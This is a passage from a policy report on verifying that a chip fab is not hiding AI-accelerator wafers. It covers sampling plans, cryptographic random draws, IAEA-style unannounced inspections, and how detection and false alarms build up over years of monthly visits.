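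Laboratory time is therefore the scarce resource. If one set of equipment could handle a wafer's dies in two weeks, 92 wafers a month would keep more than 40 sets busy. Checks on the control features built into chips would also need this equipment, and Scher and Thiergart expect that these checks may require many tests while a chip is still in development.

X-rays may eventually make destructive tests unnecessary. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) describe a way to map all the wiring of an advanced processor without damaging it. But *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that the industry still has no great options for fast, nondestructive imaging in its own laboratories at resolutions below 500 nm.

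### Curtailed and double sampling

In curtailed sampling, inspectors stop as soon as no further result could change the decision. Under the model fab's zero-acceptance plan, they can stop at the first confirmed hidden wafer. If the operator has hidden 1,000 wafers, inspectors will test about 36 on average instead of 92. If the operator has hidden none, they must test all 92, because the last wafer could still be a hidden one.

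A double sampling plan starts with a small sample and adds another only if the first is inconclusive. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, compares two plans for a batch of 1,000 items. The single plan tests 134 and accepts up to three bad ones. The double plan tests 88, accepts the batch if at most one is bad and rejects it if four or more are. Otherwise the inspector tests another 88 and accepts up to four bad items in total. Both plans have about an 8% chance of accepting a batch with 5% bad items. The average size of the double sample is

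average sample = first sample + second sample × chance of needing the second

If 1% of the items are bad, the second sample is needed about 21% of the time, so the average number tested is 106, well below 134.

This saving is possible because the plan tolerates some bad items. A plan that accepts up to three needs a large sample, and a good batch can often pass long before an inspector has tested all 134 items. A zero-acceptance plan for the same batch would need only about 45 items to keep the chance of passing it at 10% if 5% of its items were bad. Testing so small a sample in stages would save little.

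### Wald's sequential test

In sequential sampling, the inspector decides after every item whether to accept, reject or keep testing. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) set out the standard form, the sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far. For the model fab, the hypotheses are that the fab is honest and that it is hiding 2.5% of its wafers.

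Let p₀ be the chance that the test flags a randomly drawn wafer from an honest fab, and p₁ the same chance for a cheating fab. After n wafers, x of them flagged, the likelihood ratio is

R = (p₁/p₀)^x × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − x)

A ratio R of 10 means the results were ten times as likely in a cheating fab as in an honest one. Inspectors raise an alarm if R reaches an upper boundary A, pass the fab if R falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise test another wafer.

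The boundaries follow from the error rates that the parties accept. Let α be the false alarm probability and β the chance of a miss. Any series of results that ends in an alarm is at least A times as likely in a cheating fab as in an honest one. Adding up all such series gives

1 − β ≥ Aα, so A ≤ (1 − β)/α

Any series that ends in a pass is at most B times as likely in a cheating fab. Therefore

β ≤ B(1 − α), so B ≥ β/(1 − α)

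Wald's test uses these two limits as its boundaries. R usually jumps slightly past a boundary instead of landing on it, so the real error rates differ a little from the chosen ones. With α at 1% and β at 10%, the chance of a false alarm cannot exceed 1.1% and the chance of a miss cannot exceed 10.1%.

Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. The method also suits a fab's output reasonably well. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* allows such plans for an isolated batch if it is large and the expected share of bad items is well below 10%.

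### Why an honest fab saves nothing

Suppose the test wrongly flags 0.1% of honest wafers, so p₀ is 0.001, and set p₁ at 0.025. The upper boundary is 0.9/0.01, or 90, and the lower one is 0.1/0.99, or about 0.101. A flagged wafer multiplies R by 25, while a clean one multiplies it by only 0.976. R starts at 1, so an honest fab must produce 95 clean wafers in a row to pass. The fixed sample was 92, so the sequential test saves nothing. (A cheating fab's honest wafers can also trigger false flags, which raises p₁ to about 0.026 and reduces the run to 91. That would save one wafer.)

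No other stopping rule would save many more tests at an honest fab. If inspectors pass a fab after m clean wafers, a fab with 2.5% hidden wafers passes at least 0.975^m of the time, so m must be at least 91 to keep this chance below 10%. Stopping early mainly saves tests when a fab is cheating, because one hidden wafer is much stronger evidence than one clean wafer. An inspectorate that expects most fabs to be honest should plan to test nearly the full sample every month.

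A false flag makes the sequential test longer. One flag raises R to at most 25, which is too low for an alarm. A second flag triggers the alarm if inspectors have seen no more than 79 clean wafers by then. If no second flag appears, the fab needs 227 clean wafers in all to pass. On average, an honest fab would need about 108 tests and a cheating one about 86.

Inspectors can usually do better by retesting a flagged wafer with a more conclusive method. With 92 wafers and a false flag rate of 0.1%, an honest fab has a 9% chance of at least one flag, and clearing it normally takes one extra test. Wald's sequential test is more useful when nobody can resolve a doubtful result. A fixed plan would then have to tolerate one flag. It would need 155 wafers for a 10% chance of a miss, and its false alarm probability would be 1.1%. Wald's test would save almost a third of those wafers at an honest fab.

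Testing in stages can also take too long. *Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that even double sampling can be impractical for slow tests, such as food tests that take two or three days. If each destructive analysis took two weeks, testing 95 wafers one after another would take more than three and a half years. Inspectors would have to test many wafers at once, and would lose most of the benefit of stopping early. They would also need a limit on how long an undecided test could continue. The ISO (2017) standard on sequential plans provides for this with "curtailment values".

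### The danger of looking too often

Inspectors who try to save wafers informally, by checking the results of a fixed-size test as they come in, raise the false alarm probability. Suppose they plan to compare the declared and measured yields of 24 wafers, with a threshold that an honest fab exceeds 1% of the time. If they apply the same 1% rule after 12 wafers and again after 24, an honest fab has two chances to exceed the threshold by bad luck, and the overall false alarm probability is about 1.7%. Each further check raises it, and an inspector who could keep adding wafers without limit would eventually accuse every honest fab.

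Wald's boundaries account for checking the results repeatedly. Any series of results that brings R to 100 is at least 100 times as likely in a cheating fab as in an honest one, so an honest fab has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching that level. Curtailing a fixed plan is also safe, because inspectors stop only when the remaining results cannot change the outcome.

Looking at results early can also increase misses. If inspectors stopped after 46 clean wafers, a fab with 1,000 hidden wafers would pass 31% of the time instead of 10%. The agreement should therefore fix in advance when inspectors will look at the results and what they may decide each time.

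### Screening every wafer and destroying a few

Inspectors can make a larger saving by first giving every drawn wafer a quick, nondestructive screen, such as a microscope image of two fields. They then use destructive analysis only on the flagged wafers and a random subset of the rest. Nuclear inspectors combine cheap and precise tests in a similar way in their nested plans.

Suppose the screen flags 80% of ordinary hidden wafers and 2% of honest ones, and that destructive analysis is always right. Inspectors draw 115 wafers and screen them all. They then take apart dies from every flagged wafer and from 12 randomly chosen unflagged wafers.

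The operator escapes detection if the screen flags no hidden wafer and the random subset contains none. With a sample of 115, the size already calculated for a test that recognizes 80% of hidden wafers, there is a 9.8% chance that the screen flags none of them. In that case, about 0.5% of the unflagged wafers are hidden, and a random subset of 12 will contain none of these about 94% of the time. The chance of a miss is 0.098 × 0.94, or 9.2%, so the detection probability is about 91%. If the operator is honest, this plan needs about 14 destructive tests a month instead of 92.

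That calculation assumes that the operator doesn't lower the screen's 80% detection rate. If the operator designs the hidden chips to pass the screen every time, only testing the random subset can expose them, and the detection probability falls to 27%. The table shows the effect of enlarging the subset.

| Unflagged wafers chosen for destructive analysis | Destructive tests a month at an honest fab | Detection if hidden chips are undisguised | Detection if hidden chips always pass the screen |
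|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 90% | 0% |
| 12 | 14 | 91% | 27% |
| 28 | 30 | 92% | 51% |
| 56 | 58 | 93% | 76% |
| 92 | 94 | 94% | 91% |

The random subset hardly matters for catching undisguised chips, but it is the only protection against disguised ones, and detecting those with 90% probability again takes about 92 destructive tests. The parties should therefore decide what chance they want inspectors to have of catching an operator who has defeated the screen, and choose the size of the subset to match. A 27% chance would deter only an operator whose gain from cheating was less than about 37% of the penalty.

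An operator can imitate the general appearance of a permitted chip, but it can't make a wafer with 60 large dies look like one with several hundred small ones, so the most plausible disguise for an accelerator is another large processor. If only 10,000 of the model fab's 40,000 wafers carried large dies, the operator would have to put all 1,000 disguised wafers among them. Inspectors could then have a 90% chance of detection with 23 destructive tests in that stratum, and rely on the screen to find large dies anywhere else. This seems the most promising way to save destructive tests without trusting the operator, as long as the screen measures die size reliably.

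Inspectors also have to trust the laboratory. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes, suggests adding deliberately altered chips to the test batch to catch laboratories that don't do the work. The notes don't specify what should happen if a laboratory misses a planted chip or reports an altered one that nobody planted.

### Follow-up samples and reserve wafers

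After a suspicious result, inspectors should start with the extra tests from which they will learn the most. Screening the other 24 wafers in the lot is quick and shows whether the operator filled the whole lot with suspect wafers or hid a single one in it. A second random sample from the rest of the month's output then helps distinguish a mislabeled lot from a large diversion. Both steps require the fab to hold its wafers until the inspectors have finished.

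A clean follow-up sample should not automatically clear the fab. Suppose the agreement treated a hidden wafer as an innocent mistake whenever a second sample of 92 was clean. An operator with 1,000 hidden wafers would escape the first sample 10% of the time and be caught but then cleared another 9% of the time, so the detection probability would drop from 90% to 81%. Restoring it to 90% would require 118 wafers in each sample. Counting the first confirmed hidden wafer as a detection, and using the second sample only to judge how serious the problem is, would be simpler.

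The operator can dispute the result of a destructive analysis after the evidence is gone. The workshop notes suggest doing the analysis in public to address this. If a wafer was printed with one set of masks, inspectors can more easily analyze one die and seal several others from the same wafer, so that the operator or a third laboratory can repeat the test.

Reserves can also postpone destructive tests that may never be necessary. Inspectors could seal all 92 drawn wafers, analyze 12 immediately and keep the other 80. If a whistleblower came forward months later, the inspectors could analyze the rest and reach the full 90% detection probability for the month sampled. An operator would also have to consider that a disguise that works today might fail against a better test next year. However, late detection does not stop anyone from using the hidden chips in the meantime.

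Reserving whole wafers could hold back too many dies. If all the reserved wafers carried accelerators, a year's worth would contain about 33,000 working dies, more than the goal quantity. Keeping only two dies from random positions on each wafer would reduce the reserve to about 2,200 dies and let the fab ship the rest.

### Smaller samples for trusted fabs

Some auditing plans also use fewer tests when the auditor already trusts the organization. ISO 28596, a 2022 standard for audits and product inspection, combines this adjustment with double sampling. The auditor chooses a tolerable share of errors, a confidence level and a level of trust. Trust is low if the auditor has no earlier experience with the organization or if that experience was bad, and high if there is strong evidence of good performance. The organization passes if the first sample contains no errors. If it contains a few,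 the auditor draws a second, larger sample.

The table gives the first sample at 70% confidence, the lowest level in the standard. The last column applies the 2% plan to the model fab with 1,000 hidden wafers.

| Trust | First sample, 1% tolerated | First sample, 2% tolerated | Chance that the 2% sample contains no hidden wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 181 | 91 | 10% |
| Medium | 148 | 74 | 15% |
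| High | 120 | 60 | 22% |

High trust saves 31 wafers but more than doubles the chance that a cheating fab passes at the first stage. The second stage is also lenient. In one ISO example, an auditor who tolerates 5% errors accepts a set of stock records after finding four errors in the first 52 records and seven in the next 185.

ISO expects earlier results to guide the choice of trust level and sees this as an incentive to improve. That is reasonable for a company's bookkeeping, but against an adversary it has the same weakness as skip-lot inspection. A government could comply for a year to earn the smaller sample, then start hiding wafers. The parties would probably also disagree about how much trust a rival deserved, and therefore about the sample size.

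If an agreement did use ISO 28596, inspectors should keep the trust level at "low" and treat any confirmed hidden wafer as a detection. They could reward a good record without changing the detection probability, for instance by releasing wafers for packaging as soon as the screen is complete and the reserve dies are under seal.

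## Making the selection random, verifiable and unannounced

Every detection probability so far assumes that the operator can't foresee or influence the draw. If the operator of the model fab learned half of the 92 selections in advance, it could keep hidden wafers out of those places, and only the other 46 draws could detect them. The detection probability would fall from about 90% to 69%.

Influencing the draw does similar damage. The operator knows where its hidden wafers are, so it can tell at once whether a selection would expose it. If it found a pretext for one redraw, the detection probability would drop to 81%. With six redraws, the probability would drop below 50%.

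Cryptographers and election officials have well-tested methods of random selection that nobody can predict or manipulate, and nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with unannounced visits. Nobody appears to have combined these practices in a fab. The figures for the model fab are illustrative calculations.

### A draw that neither side controls

The selection has six steps:

1. The operator freezes the declared list and commits to it.
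2. Each side picks a secret random number and commits to it.
3. Both sides reveal their numbers and check them against the commitments.
4. A published program combines the two numbers and expands the result into a long random series.
5. The program uses the series to pick wafers, giving each its intended chance.
6. Inspectors secure the picked wafers at once.

Committing to a number means fixing it without revealing it. In *An authenticated and secure accounting system for international emissions trading*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) designed such a draw to choose which firms an international verifier would visit. They compare a commitment to a locked safe that the sender hands to the recipient. The recipient can't see inside, and the sender can no longer change the contents.

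The usual tool for committing to a list before revealing it is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash, or work back from a hash to an unpredictable text. If the operator gives inspectors the hash of its list on Monday and the list itself on Tuesday, they can hash the list and compare the two hashes to see whether it has changed.

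Hashing a small number does not hide it. If inspectors committed to a number between 1 and 40,000, the operator could hash all 40,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Each side therefore adds a long random string to its number before hashing, and later reveals both. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020) also includes the details of the draw in the hash, so that nobody can reuse a commitment made for a different list. The hash should include the sender's name too. Otherwise the operator could copy the inspectors' commitment, wait for them to reveal their number and string, and then repeat both. With some ways of combining the two numbers, the result would then always be zero.

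A list of ten wafers can illustrate the method of Li and colleagues. Suppose the inspectors have committed to 7 and the operator to 8. The sum, 15, leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 10, so they pick wafer 5. (A remainder of 0 would mean wafer 10.) They remove wafer 5 from the list and repeat the process with the other nine, now dividing by 9. If the new numbers are 4 and 4, the remainder is 8, so they pick the eighth wafer still on the list, which is wafer 9. Eight wafers are then left. If the next numbers are 6 and 3, the sum of 9 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8, so the last pick is wafer 1.

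Whatever number the operator chooses, each of the inspectors' ten possible numbers leads to a different wafer. If the inspectors choose at random, all ten wafers are equally likely, even if the operator always says 8. The operator has the same protection against dishonest inspectors. Without commitments, an operator who saw the inspectors' 7 and wanted wafer 3 would answer 6.

Exchanging numbers 92 times would be tedious, so each side can instead commit to one very long number. The program combines the two into a seed, then hashes the seed together with 1, with 2 and so on. The resulting series looks random, but anyone with the seed can reproduce it, so both sides can rerun the selection on their own computers.

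Converting the series into wafer numbers can make some wafers more likely to be picked than others. If the program took numbers from 0 to 65,535, a common range in computing, and used the remainder after dividing by 40,000, the first 25,536 wafers on the list would be twice as likely to be picked as the last 14,464. An operator who put its 1,000 hidden wafers at the end of the list would cut the detection probability to 76%. The program can avoid this by discarding any number of 40,000 or more and moving on to the next. If the plan takes one wafer per lot and the lots are equal in size, the program can also skip wafers from lots it has already drawn.

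### Freezing the list without exposing it

A complete list of a fab's output would reveal much about its customers and yields. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) addresses a similar problem in talks with North Korea, which might refuse to declare all its nuclear sites because the list could be used to choose targets. In the proposed scheme, the state commits to the whole declaration at the start but reveals it one entry at a time.

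A Merkle tree would let inspectors check the full entries for 92 wafers without seeing all 40,000. The operator would hash each wafer's entry, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until a single hash remained, and give inspectors only that final hash. To open one wafer's entry, the operator would show the entry and the neighboring hash at each level, and inspectors could then recalculate the final hash and check that it matches. For 40,000 wafers, that takes 16 neighboring hashes, which reveal nothing about the other entries as long as each entry includes its own random string.

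Inspectors would still need some information about the rest of the list. The labels that divide it into strata have to be readable, though code names might do. Inspectors would also want the total number of good dies. Li and colleagues use a kind of commitment that can be added up, so a verifier can check a declared total without seeing the individual figures. They warn that someone could cheat by entering a negative figure. In a fab, the operator could make a false total appear correct by listing one wafer with minus 30,000 good dies, so the operator would also have to prove that every count lay within a sensible range.

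Hash functions can become insecure over time. Researchers have produced two documents with the same hash under SHA-1, once a standard function. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions so that the commitment holds if any one of them is secure. Two rival governments could then each contribute a function they trust. Even a perfect commitment proves only that the list has not changed, not that it is accurate or complete.

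### When one side refuses to reveal

A joint draw is weakest when one side has revealed its number and the other has not. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (Mell, Kelsey and Shook, 2019) describes a party that waits for the other's number, works out the result, dislikes it and claims that a system failure has destroyed its own number. If the two sides then start again, that party gets another chance at a result it prefers.

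Some systems make each party post a bond, which it forfeits if it does not reveal its number. A government hiding 30,000 accelerators might be willing to lose the bond. Mell and colleagues also mention time-lock puzzles, which anyone can solve after, for example, an hour of computing, so a refusal only delays the result. They propose a series in which each number is the hash of the next. A party publishes the first number and reveals one more at each draw, so it cannot choose a different number later. If it keeps the final number in a second location, it can recalculate the whole series and has no excuse for losing any of it. It could still refuse to reveal a number, but the refusal would be clearly deliberate, and the agreement could treat it as a violation.

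*Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) makes the order of the reveals random, so nobody can count on going last. This is less useful with only two parties, because a cheating operator would still go last half the time.

Two teams in the same room can avoid the problem without cryptography. Each team writes its number on paper, seals it in an opaque envelope and leaves it on a table in full view. Neither can then withhold its number, because the other can open both envelopes. A blank page would count as zero, and the other team's number alone would still make the draw random.

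### Dice and randomness beacons

Election officials often use dice. After Colorado's 2025 election, officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce a 20-digit seed, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). State rules set the meeting for the thirteenth day after the election, so nobody can wait for a convenient moment, according to Verified Voting's *Audit Laws*. In November 2026, randomly picked state employees in Georgia also rolled 20 dice to begin audits in 20 counties, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026).

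Dice are easy to understand but could be loaded. To guard against this, each side in a fab inspection could bring its own set and roll at the same time. If they added each digit from one set to the matching digit from the other and kept only the last digit of each sum, the seed would be random as long as one set was fair.

A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one that publishes a signed, time-stamped number every minute. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists sampling lots for quality checks among the uses of beacons. One goal is to stop auditors from biasing selections "or being accused of it".

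Mell and colleagues point out that whoever runs such a machine, or breaks into it, can predict and influence its numbers. A rival government would therefore be unlikely to rely on a US agency. It might have more confidence in drand, a beacon that many organizations run jointly and that needs a minimum number of them to contribute to each output.

Market prices are another public source of randomness that no single party controls. *High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (Onofri, Shternshis and colleagues, 2026) found that five minutes of trading in 11 cryptocurrencies would have supplied enough randomness at any time in 2025. It also reports that when the city of Takoma Park used financial data to audit its 2009 election, the independent auditor obtained slightly different prices. Even a tiny difference changes the whole sample, and nobody can easily tell a harmless glitch from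 an attempt to try several versions of the data.

If inspectors use a beacon, the agreement should specify in advance which of its numbers will determine the sample. A random sample of 92 of the model fab's 1,600 lots has about a 6% chance of including any particular lot. But an inspector who could choose freely among an hour's worth of numbers from the NIST beacon would have a 97% chance of finding one that selected a particular lot they wanted to inspect.

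A beacon works well as a third contribution to the joint draw. If its number is published after both sides have revealed theirs, neither side knows the result when revealing its own number, so neither gains by refusing to reveal. A corrupt beacon operator could then choose a number that favors one side, unless the operator had committed to the number beforehand. NIST's beacon format includes such a commitment.

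### How nuclear inspectors arrive unannounced

INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, normally requires the agency to give a state at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. Paragraph 84 lets the agency carry out some routine inspections without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". The agency must try to limit the disruption and, where practicable, tell the state the general periods in which to expect inspections.

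The IAEA uses short notice random inspections at fuel fabrication plants, choosing the dates at random and giving little warning. These inspections depend on mailbox declarations, in which the operator regularly reports its receipts, products and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, explain that the operator also agrees to hold each item for a set time. It must declare each item before knowing whether inspectors will come to check it, and the item must be there if they do.

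More frequent inspections cost the inspectors more money but shorten the time the operator must pay to hold items. For a model enrichment plant, Boyer and colleagues calculate that six inspections a year would require a holding time of 32 days, while 18 would require 11 days. They consider 10 to 14 inspections a year, with holding times of 20 to 14 days, a workable compromise.

Sanborn and Lu's *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection* covers three trials at fuel plants. At a General Electric plant in 1989 and 1990, inspectors gave two hours' notice but did not meet their goal of covering all shipments and receipts, apparently in part because they had no mailbox. A 1993 trial at a Westinghouse plant used a mailbox and was largely successful, although a small percentage of items left the plant or went into production before anyone could check them. In the Swedish trial,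 inspectors reached the process area within 30 minutes, and the operator favored the approach.

Centrifuge enrichment plants are a closer parallel to fabs, because their owners guard the technology as well as the material. Under an approach agreed in 1983, operators let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours, about four to 12 times a year. The IAEA calls this limited frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may look around, measure radiation, take samples and apply seals, but the arrangement is designed to protect sensitive details of the process.

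### How much notice a fab could exploit

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates surprise inspections of fabs as possible now, though labor-intensive. The value of these inspections would depend on what the operator could do between learning of a visit and losing access to the wafers. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Time available | What the operator could do | What would counter it |
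|---|---|---|
| A minute | Rename a lot in the software | A mailbox declaration made before the notice |
| An hour | Swap wafers between carriers or send lots to another building | Cameras on the storage units and exits |
| A day | Re-engrave wafers or ship lots off site | Seals and inspectors at the storage units |
| Two weeks | Cut and package the hidden dies | An agreed holding time |
| Some months | Make genuine wafers to replace hidden ones | Stock balances and regular checks of the floor |

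Two hours' notice would therefore be too long for a fab without cameras. Boyer and colleagues proposed cameras to watch the plant between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival. Inspectors should also draw the sample only once they are at the storage units and nobody can move a carrier unseen. A sample of 92 contains only 2.3 hidden wafers on average, so an operator with a few genuine spares and a short time alone with the carriers might be able to replace every hidden wafer in the sample.

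Wafers spend months in production, which makes them harder to hide from inspectors. An operator who started 40 full lots of hidden wafers every month would have about 120 such lots on the factory floor at any time. Removing them at short notice would leave traces in the machine logs and could ruin wafers waiting for a time-sensitive step.

Finished wafers can leave much faster, so they need a mailbox and a holding time. If the operator declared each lot after its probe test and held it for 14 days, about 18,700 wafers would be in storage at any time. Inspectors who came on a random day each month and drew 92 of them would still have a 90% chance of catching an operator who finished its hidden wafers at a steady rate. But if the operator finished all 1,000 hidden wafers on the same day, they would be in storage for only 14 days out of 30, and the detection probability would be about 46%. Inspectors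 could prevent this by having the fab hold every lot until they had made that month's draw.

Entry requirements can also reveal an inspection in advance. An inspector who has to apply for a visa may give the government weeks of warning, so an agreement should provide for long-term visas or resident inspectors. In the cleanroom, where a speck of dust can ruin a die, everyone wears special suits and can bring in only approved equipment. Inspectors should complete cleanroom training in advance and keep their cleaned equipment on site under seal. For most finished wafers, they may not need to enter the cleanroom, because the fab can send the carriers to an inspection room. Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors may not operate a plant or direct its staff, and must ask the operator to do what they need. The same rule seems sensible in a fab, where inspectors would watch the operator's staff run the sorting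 machine.

To protect trade secrets, the agreement could copy the IAEA's managed access, in which a state may ask for arrangements to shield commercially sensitive information, as long as inspectors can still do their work. The operator could cover screens that show machine settings and keep inspectors to an agreed route. The two sides should settle these details before the first visit, because arguing about them at the door would give the operator time to prepare for the inspection.

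### Selected wafers that inspectors cannot see

Eventually, the operator will say that a selected wafer is broken, has left the fab or is inside a machine, and often this will be true. If 1% of the listed wafers were unavailable for innocent reasons, a sample of 92 would include at least one of them 60% of the time. But an operator who could excuse any wafer would excuse the hidden ones. Even if inspectors drew a random replacement, one such excuse per inspection would reduce the detection probability from 90% to 68%, and two would reduce it to 42%.

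Inspectors should keep an unavailable wafer in the sample until they have seen it or established what happened to it. They can also draw another wafer by taking the next number in the random series, but it should be added to the sample, not substituted for the missing one. They should give weight to an excuse only if the operator had put it in the mailbox before the draw. If a wafer was in storage when the operator froze the list but in the scrap bin an hour later, inspectors should expect a much better explanation.

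If a selected wafer is inside a machine, inspectors can simply put a hold on its lot, watch the machine's exit and collect the wafer when the step ends. If the operator says it scrapped the wafer, it should produce the pieces from the sealed scrap store, since even a fragment may carry enough of the pattern to identify the product. If the wafer left the fab before its holding time ended, that is itself a breach. Inspectors should follow the wafer to the packaging plant and, if the fab keeps sealed reserve dies from each wafer, examine those. If nothing physical remains, they should record the wafer as unverified. An agreement could limit the number of unverified wafers per year and require the operator to accept larger samples or a full investigation if it exceeds the limit.

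### Protecting the operator from the inspectors

The operator may also fairly worry that an inspector could pick a wafer that someone wants to see for reasons unrelated to the inspection, then claim it was selected at random. The fab may make chips for companies that compete with firms in the inspectors' home countries, or for its own country's military.

The joint draw largely removes this danger, because the operator's random number makes the selection random whatever the inspectors do. The operator can also rerun the program to confirm that it picks the same wafers. The rules on refusing to reveal a number have to bind both sides, since an inspector could also claim to have lost a number when the draw missed an interesting design. Inspectors could still target a product by sampling its stratum more heavily, which is another reason to publish the sampling rule in advance.

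Even a properly random draw will expose valuable designs over time. A product that made up 5% of the model fab's output would account for four or five of the 92 wafers drawn each month, or about 55 a year. The operator's protection therefore depends on what inspectors may record and take away. For most wafers, inspectors could use a computer that both sides had examined to compare an image with a sealed reference, and keep only the result.

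Inspectors will sometimes have a good reason to look at a particular lot, such as a tip from an employee. They should then ask for it openly, under a separate right to a limited number of checks of their choice. To disguise such a request as a random selection, they would need a way to rig the draw, and the operator could no longer trust any of the results.

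## Detection and false alarms over years of inspections

Inspections that would probably miss a violation in any one month can be very likely to catch it if it continues long enough. False alarms also accumulate, so a rate that looks harmless for one visit can become a serious problem over ten years. The formulas for both use elementary probability. The models of when to inspect come from nuclear safeguards and economics, and the figures for the model fab are illustrative calculations.

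### How detection builds up

Suppose each visit has a chance p of detecting a violation, and so a chance 1 − p of missing it. If the visits are independent, the chance that all k of them miss is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. Therefore

chance of detection in k visits = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each inspection has a 20% chance of detection, ten inspections will all miss about 11% of the time, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. Ten inspections at the IAEA's low verification level would therefore do almost as well as one at its high level.

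This holds only if the operator is still cheating at every visit, the draws are independent and the evidence is still there. If the model fab's operator hid 100 wafers in one month and then stopped, that month's sample of 92 would have a 21% chance of including at least one of them. Samples from later months would not raise that chance. If the operator hid 100 wafers every month, the chance of having sampled at least one would reach 90% after ten months.

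Correlated failures are more harmful, because inspectors may not know about them. Suppose there is an even chance that the operator has found a disguise that defeats every test the inspectors use. Otherwise, each visit has a 40% chance of detecting the violation. The average is still 20% per visit, but ten visits would almost always expose an undisguised violation and never a disguised one. The overall chance of detection would be about 50%, compared with 89% if the visits were independent, and a hundred more visits could not raise it above 50%.

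A different kind of test might catch a violation that repeating the same test would miss. Avenhaus and Krieger note that, within a single visit, inspectors may multiply the chance that a check of seals misses a violation by the chance that their other checks miss it only if the checks are independent. In a fab, a microscope and a stock balance would probably fail for different reasons, but the same disguise might well work against two microscopes.

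### Hiding a little every month

An operator could spread the goal quantity of 30,000 accelerators evenly over a year by hiding about 83 wafers a month. Each monthly sample of 92 has a 90% chance of catching the whole quantity if it is hidden in one month, but only a 17% chance of catching a twelfth of it. The months behave like strata, so the operator's chances of escaping detection in each month multiply to 10% over the year, the same as if it had hidden everything in one month.

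| Time since the operator started | Accelerators hidden so far | Chance of detection so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2,500 | 17% |
| 3 months | 7,500 | 44% |
| 6 months | 15,000 | 68% |
| 9 months | 22,500 | 82% |
| 12 months | 30,000 | 90% |
| 24 months | 60,000 | 99% |

A goal of 30,000 accelerators a year therefore needs no more sampling than a goal of 30,000 a month. For the year's output of 480,000 wafers, the IAEA formula gives a sample of 1,104, or twelve monthly samples of 92. But the parties would have to accept that inspectors might take a year to reach a 90% chance of detection. To reach it by mid-year against an operator working at this pace, inspectors would have to double the monthly sample to 184.

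If the operator kept hiding wafers, inspectors would take just under six months on average to find one. By then, the operator would have hidden enough wafers for about 14,000 accelerators.

### Evidence that leaves the fab

The value of a late detection depends on what has happened to the chips by then. Suppose it takes three months to put hidden dies to use. If inspectors found the violation after six months, about 7,500 accelerators would already be running and another 7,500 would still be in preparation.

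Nuclear analysts call the longest acceptable delay in detection the critical time. Avenhaus and Krieger criticize the idea because a serious international response may take weeks or months after detection, much longer than it takes to turn nuclear material into a weapon. Negotiators could allow for this by subtracting the response time when they set the deadline for detection. If hidden chips took three months to put to use and governments needed two months to confirm a finding and act on it, inspectors would have one month to make the finding.

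Inspectors also lose the best evidence quickly in a fab. One of Avenhaus and Krieger's examples is spent nuclear fuel stored in sealed casks. If someone opens a cask, the seal stays broken, so inspectors have another chance to find it at every later inspection. A finished wafer is normally in only one monthly draw before the fab cuts it up and ships the chips. After that, inspectors have to rely on stock balances, machine logs and whatever they can find in data centers. Sealed reserve dies would help only if the original sample had included a hidden wafer.

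The fab could preserve evidence for longer by keeping one failed die from every wafer. These dies have little commercial value, and most would still show which product the wafer carried. If inspectors later developed a better test or received a tip, they could draw a new sample from an earlier month. However, they would need to watch the dies being cut and sealed, or the operator could substitute a die from a declared wafer.

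### How false alarms build up

If each visit to an honest fab has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, monthly inspections have about an 11% chance of producing at least one in a year. Over ten years, or 120 visits, the chance is about 70%. An inspectorate that visited ten honest fabs every month would have the same chance within one year.

Inspectors can reduce this chance by setting the threshold for the whole period. The table applies such a threshold to the comparison of declared and measured yields, for an operator who hides 30,000 dies in a month by understating every wafer's yield. It assumes a random error of one die per wafer and no systematic error.

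| Chance of at least one false alarm in ten years | False alarm probability per visit | Alarm threshold (standard deviations) | Wafers to retest for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 2.33 | 24 |
| 10% | 0.09% | 3.13 | 35 |
| 1% | 0.008% | 3.76 | 46 |

Drawing 22 more wafers a visit, on top of the 92 inspectors have already drawn to look for the wrong product, cuts the ten-year chance from 70% to 1%. This seems well worth the effort.

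They could also keep the 1% threshold and treat a first alarm only as a reason to retest. If the retest were independent and also had a 1% false alarm probability, an honest fab would fail both tests on about one visit in 10,000, and the chance of this happening over ten years would be about 1%. The retest would also sometimes clear a guilty fab. If it confirmed a real falsification 95% of the time, a detection probability of 90% would fall to about 86%.

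A retest on the same machine is not independent, because the machine's systematic error affects both results and persists from month to month. The 70% figure would not hold either, because the false alarms would recur at a few fabs instead of being scattered among all of them. Inspectors should retest on different equipment before they treat a run of alarms as strong evidence.

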